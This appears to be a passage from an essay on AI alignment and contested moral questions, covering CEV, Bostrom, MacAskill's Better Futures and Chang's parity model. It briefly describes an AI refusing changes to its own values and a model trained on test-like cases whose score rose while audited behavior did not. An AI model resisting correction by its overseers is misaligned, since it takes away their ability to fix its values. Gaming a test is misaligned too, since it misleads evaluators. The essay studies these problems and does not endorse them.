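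How far training carries over to new situations is partly an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models then almost never misbehaved in a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas themselves, which is a rather different task from giving advice. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. When the researchers instead trained a model on cases resembling the test, its test score improved but its behavior in separate audits did not.

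This counts against the view that training can teach only the behavior it directly rewards. But it doesn't supply the ε that the proof requires. A test covers only situations its designers thought of, and a low rate of misbehavior there doesn't limit how large the worst error could be elsewhere. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), also reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

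## Moral dilemmas put to a powerful AI

Even if developers could give an AI exactly the value target they wanted, they would still have to decide what it should do about moral questions on which thoughtful people disagree. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill only one. For an AI's makers, such dilemmas are the closest counterpart of the hard choices in Yudkowsky's post. If people still disagree after decades of argument, perhaps neither answer is much better than the other, and a value target doesn't need to include the right one.

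### Survival before trolley problems

Yudkowsky doesn't ask that an AI get trolley problems right, because his bar for success is much lower, not because the options are nearly tied. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he calls trolley problems "not an interesting subproblem" and says that if anyone survives, the developers have solved alignment. He also doesn't ask that an AI share exact human values or argue well about dilemmas on which fairly reasonable people disagree. He would settle for one that performs a single enormous task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people.

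Yudkowsky is ranking problems by urgency, which leaves open how much the dilemmas matter. He wants an AI to stop anyone else from building a deadly AI, and it could do that without a view on trolley problems. People could continue to debate those problems afterwards. If the same AI went on to shape the whole future, survival would be too low a bar, because people could survive in a society that kept them happy but gave them no autonomy.

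Yudkowsky had ranked the problems in much the same way long before, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wrote that choosing something good for an AI to do is easier than finding a design that doesn't wipe out humanity, and that people argue about the first because it is more fun. But he warned that a project could solve every other problem and still fail to choose something good.

### A procedure instead of answers

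Because CEV is a procedure, its programmers don't answer moral questions themselves. Yudkowsky repeated this with some exasperation in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a few months after the post on hard choices. He is a strong individualist who imagines a good superintelligence setting up better rules for the world and then fading into the background, but he thinks he has no business programming even that into it.

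The 2004 document proposes rules for when people's wishes conflict. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for uncertainty about what someone would want, and "muddle" for wishes that contradict themselves, as when a person would complain whether or not they got a banana. The AI acts on wishes that many people would share strongly, with little spread or muddle, and that few would strongly oppose. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference among 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one among 60 percent.

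The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI leaves the options open and waits. If their wishes are too chaotic to work out, a young AI calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down rather than guess.

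So CEV could leave the trolley problem unanswered, but its designers would face other moral questions. Suppose 60 percent of people want something with a strength of 1 each, and 10 percent oppose it with a strength of 8 each. Adding up strengths gives 60 for and 80 against, while counting people gives 60 for and 10 against. The designers must choose a rule and decide whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky starts with the people now alive, so animal suffering counts only if those people would care about it.

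Yudkowsky hoped to reduce the burden on programmers by letting the procedure rewrite itself. Programmers "do not need to be perfect", he wrote, but their first version must work well enough to answer extremely complex questions. He admitted that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different final versions, each stable by its own standards. He also reclassified the rules about agreement in the same document, because requiring broad agreement could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first version.

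In the comments on the 2008 post, Robin Hanson objected that valuing a procedure's choices is still a value judgment, and that many people would see trying to impose it as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that someone who offers to divide a pie into equal shares isn't on the same moral level as someone who seizes all of it, even though both act on values. That answers the charge of selfishness, but people also disagree about what a fair share is, so Hanson is right that the designers cannot stay neutral on every moral question.

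### Whether a flawed AI would correct itself

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more hopeful about imperfect designs. In the section "Getting close enough" of *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that designers should aim for a system reliable enough to recognize its own failings, even if its design isn't the best possible. In his view, a superintelligence with sound foundations would gradually repair itself and then do as much good as if it had been perfect from the start.

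An AI judges a proposed repair to its values by the values it already has. Suppose it cares only about happiness, and someone asks to add autonomy to its goals. If it expects the change to reduce happiness, it will refuse. Yudkowsky noted in 2004 that an AI maximizing a fixed utility function won't let anyone tamper with that function.

Self-correction works better if the AI wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, and treats its present values as a best guess. Such an AI has a reason to listen to arguments for autonomy. But it still needs a standard for telling good arguments from bad ones, and if that standard is wrong, the AI may move its values further from the truth. Bostrom's argument therefore reduces how much designers must get right, but they must still get right both the AI's willingness to change and its standard for changing.

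### Two theories and one future

A moral question can be hard because two theories conflict, even when everything depends on which is correct. Total utilitarians think the best future has the greatest sum of well-being. Average utilitarians think it has the most well-being per person. Suppose an AI can use the same resources to create either of two futures, and leave out everyone who lived before:

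| | Crowded future | Small future |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 trillion | 1 billion |
| Well-being of each | 1 | 100 |
| Value on the total view, best = 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Value on the average view, best = 100 | 1 | 100 |

If each 1 in the last two rows is rounded down to 0 and the AI gives each theory a 50 percent chance of being correct, both futures have an expected value of 50, so the AI has no reason to prefer either. Whichever it picks, it has a 50 percent chance of losing all 100 points, which is an expected loss of 50. The tie comes from the AI's ignorance, as with the student choosing between chemistry and history, and finding out which theory is correct before acting would be worth 50 points. But nobody knows how to settle population ethics the way a summer job might settle the student's choice. The AI can still avoid irreversible steps while people keep thinking.

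Splitting the resources equally would have a lower expected value than choosing either future outright. It would produce 5 trillion people with a well-being of 1 and half a billion with a well-being of 100. A total utilitarian would score this mixture at about 50, but an average utilitarian would score it at about 1, because the average well-being is only 1.01. The expected value would be about 26.

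The tie also depends on scoring both theories from 0 to 100. If the total view's best future were worth 10,000 on a common scale and the average view's best were still worth 100, the expected values would be 5,000 and 50. The AI would then choose the crowded future, even though its confidence in the total view had not changed. There is no agreed way to set such a scale.

### What a modest moral mistake could cost

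The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) makes the largest recent case for worrying about such questions in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organization Forethought. In "No Easy Eutopia", he and Fin Moorhouse argue that a civilization could avoid every obvious catastrophe and still miss most of the value it could have achieved. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as an even gamble between the two.

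They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, with war over and nature restored. These people might treat vast numbers of conscious digital minds as property. They might also pursue the wrong goods, if they are mistaken about whether only bliss matters or friendship and knowledge matter more. Their society might also be far too small. On the total view, a perfect society filling the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because humanity could affect some 20 billion galaxies.

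Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may behave like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their product is only 0.02. If the factors instead contributed separately and equally, the future would keep 78 percent of its value, which is their average. With five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected product is about 0.03. These low values result mostly from multiplying the factors, much as low values in Armstrong's model result from the minimum rule.

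Besides using that model, they sort moral views by how value grows with resources. If value grows in proportion to resources, a civilization must use nearly everything within reach in nearly the best way to achieve most of the possible value. They expect a few uses to be vastly better than the rest. If value has a low ceiling, reaching it may be easy, but on many such views a tiny amount of evil does great damage. In one version, a civilization spread across 10²² stars could lose more than half the achievable value if a single star's worth of resources went to bad ends.

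The remaining possibility is to subtract bads from goods first and apply the ceiling afterwards. On that view, many futures could be nearly ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject it as implausible, partly because a slight change in the balance could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-best one. The alternative also has an odd implication. If a wonderful future can be worth less than 0.5, one should prefer a 60 percent chance of the best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction to the certainty of the wonderful one. They acknowledge that this sounds strange. Someone who can't accept it has some reason to doubt that most value lies in such a narrow range.

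The argument also assumes that for any two futures, either one is better or they are equal, which the essay calls a very substantive assumption. If some futures are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal, there may be no fact about what fraction of the best future's value has been lost.

The problem of a common scale returns when the authors divide their confidence equally among three kinds of utilitarianism. They compare two plans:

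- **Cautious:** a 90 percent chance of the common-sense utopia, with 5 percent each for a near-best future and extinction.
- **Bold:** a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, 20 percent of extinction and 10 percent of dystopia.

If all three views put the same distance between extinction and the best future, the cautious plan is much better than the bold one, which is far worse than extinction. Matching the scales by comparing the views in pairs instead makes the bold plan look far better. An AI could know all the facts and probabilities and still choose disastrously because its designers had picked the wrong scale.

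Whether this matters more than Yudkowsky's bar depends on the odds of survival. MacAskill's illustration gives humanity an 80 percent chance of surviving and a future worth 10 percent of the best if it does, so the expected value is 8 percent of the best. Making survival certain would add 2 percentage points, while making the surviving future ideal would add 72. Someone closer to Yudkowsky's pessimism might put survival at 5 percent. Certain survival would then add 9.5 points and an ideal future only 4.5. Raising the lower of the two numbers to 100 percent always gains more, although this ignores how hard each is to improve.

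Moorhouse notes in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one needn't be bleak. It could have real joy and freedom, far beyond anything people have achieved so far. Another participant argued that society should focus on reliably improving conditions, since it will probably miss a narrow target anyway. MacAskill favors a state in which many moral views can flourish and society can still steer toward a near-best future, and he doesn't want anyone to commit to a particular ideal today. So even someone who thinks moral errors are extremely serious can agree with Yudkowsky that programmers shouldn't write the answers to moral dilemmas into an AI.

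### Agreement and trade

People can sometimes hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because designers worked toward flight. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would agree on what is best, even with superintelligent advisers. People would start from different values and reflect in different ways, and some wouldn't want to act on the result. If so, there would often be too little agreement for CEV to do more than keep options open. And if the correct moral view seemed alien to most people, CEV's caution about incomprehensible goals would hold the AI back from pursuing it.

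The authors are more hopeful about partial agreement combined with trade. Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and doesn't much care what happens elsewhere, while another wants as much happiness as possible in all 20 billion galaxies. If the second group leaves the Milky Way to the first, each gets nearly everything it wants, and the AI doesn't have to determine which group is right.

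This works because the two groups want different things in different places. It would fail for people who regard settling other galaxies as a catastrophe, and for average utilitarians, who can't be satisfied with a small share while trillions of people elsewhere pull the average down. Trade also gives people a motive to make threats. Someone could demand resources in exchange for not creating suffering, and if they carried out the threat, the damage might exceed all the gains from cooperation.

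### Returning the choice to people

Ruth Chang proposes that AI systems recognize hard choices and hand them back to humans. In an interview with Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), she calls this a necessary but expensive fix for alignment. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project she leads to build simple prototypes. In a hiring system, for example, two candidates might be on a par because one is more productive and the other works better with colleagues. The system would flag the choice, and the hiring committee would decide which quality to commit to. The committee's answer would settle the appointment and change how the system compared later candidates.

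A coin toss would fill the job but would not change the committee's values. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that the relation between the options always permits a random choice when they are incomparable or the chooser is uncertain, but never when they are on a par. A person in a hurry may still have other reasons to toss a coin. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang accepts that a machine might predict which option people would commit to, but if nobody actually makes the commitment, the machine's values diverge from theirs.

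This partly conflicts with CEV, which relies on predicting what people would want. But Yudkowsky also thought that humanity would have to settle some moral questions by deciding them, and that an AI couldn't extrapolate those answers. Chang's remedy doesn't fit every dilemma, though. If either total or average utilitarianism is correct regardless of what anyone thinks, committing to one won't make it true, and people would need better arguments and more time. It's also unclear who could commit on everyone's behalf, as a hiring committee can for its firm.

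A machine must also recognize when a choice is hard. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that a system which reduces everything to one score can only find an option better, worse or equal. Wang suggests giving it several scoring rules with slightly different weights and flagging any choice on which they disagree. Suppose one candidate scores 8 for productivity and 4 for teamwork, and the other scores 5 and 8. With half the weight on productivity, the second candidate wins by 6.5 to 6. With 65 percent, the first wins by 6.6 to 6.05, so the system flags the choice. Raising both of the first candidate's scores by 0.2 wouldn't remove the disagreement, as should be the case when two options are on a par. But if the designers allow only weights from 60 to 70 percent, every rule favors the first candidate and the system doesn't flag the choice. Similarly, if every rule omits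 autonomy, they could all favor an option that abolishes it, and the system wouldn't flag that choice either.

Speed is also a problem. If a system made a million decisions a day and flagged one in a thousand, people would have a thousand questions to answer each day. At ten minutes each, that would take about 21 people a full working day. A self-driving car can't wait even ten seconds for an answer, and Wang notes that handing each hard choice to the driver would be dangerous and would defeat the purpose of the car. If Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) are right that fully autonomous robots lack the power to make the commitment themselves, the car can't make it either.

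People can answer some questions in advance. Wang describes how liver transplant researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, set aside those that others clearly beat, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once policymakers have weighed fairness between regions against the total number of deaths, a computer can rank patients as soon as an organ arrives. For a dilemma nobody anticipated, a fast system needs a default, preferably one people can reverse. CEV's default of suspending itself would be reasonable for an AI planning to settle another galaxy, but not for a self-driving car in the middle of a highway.
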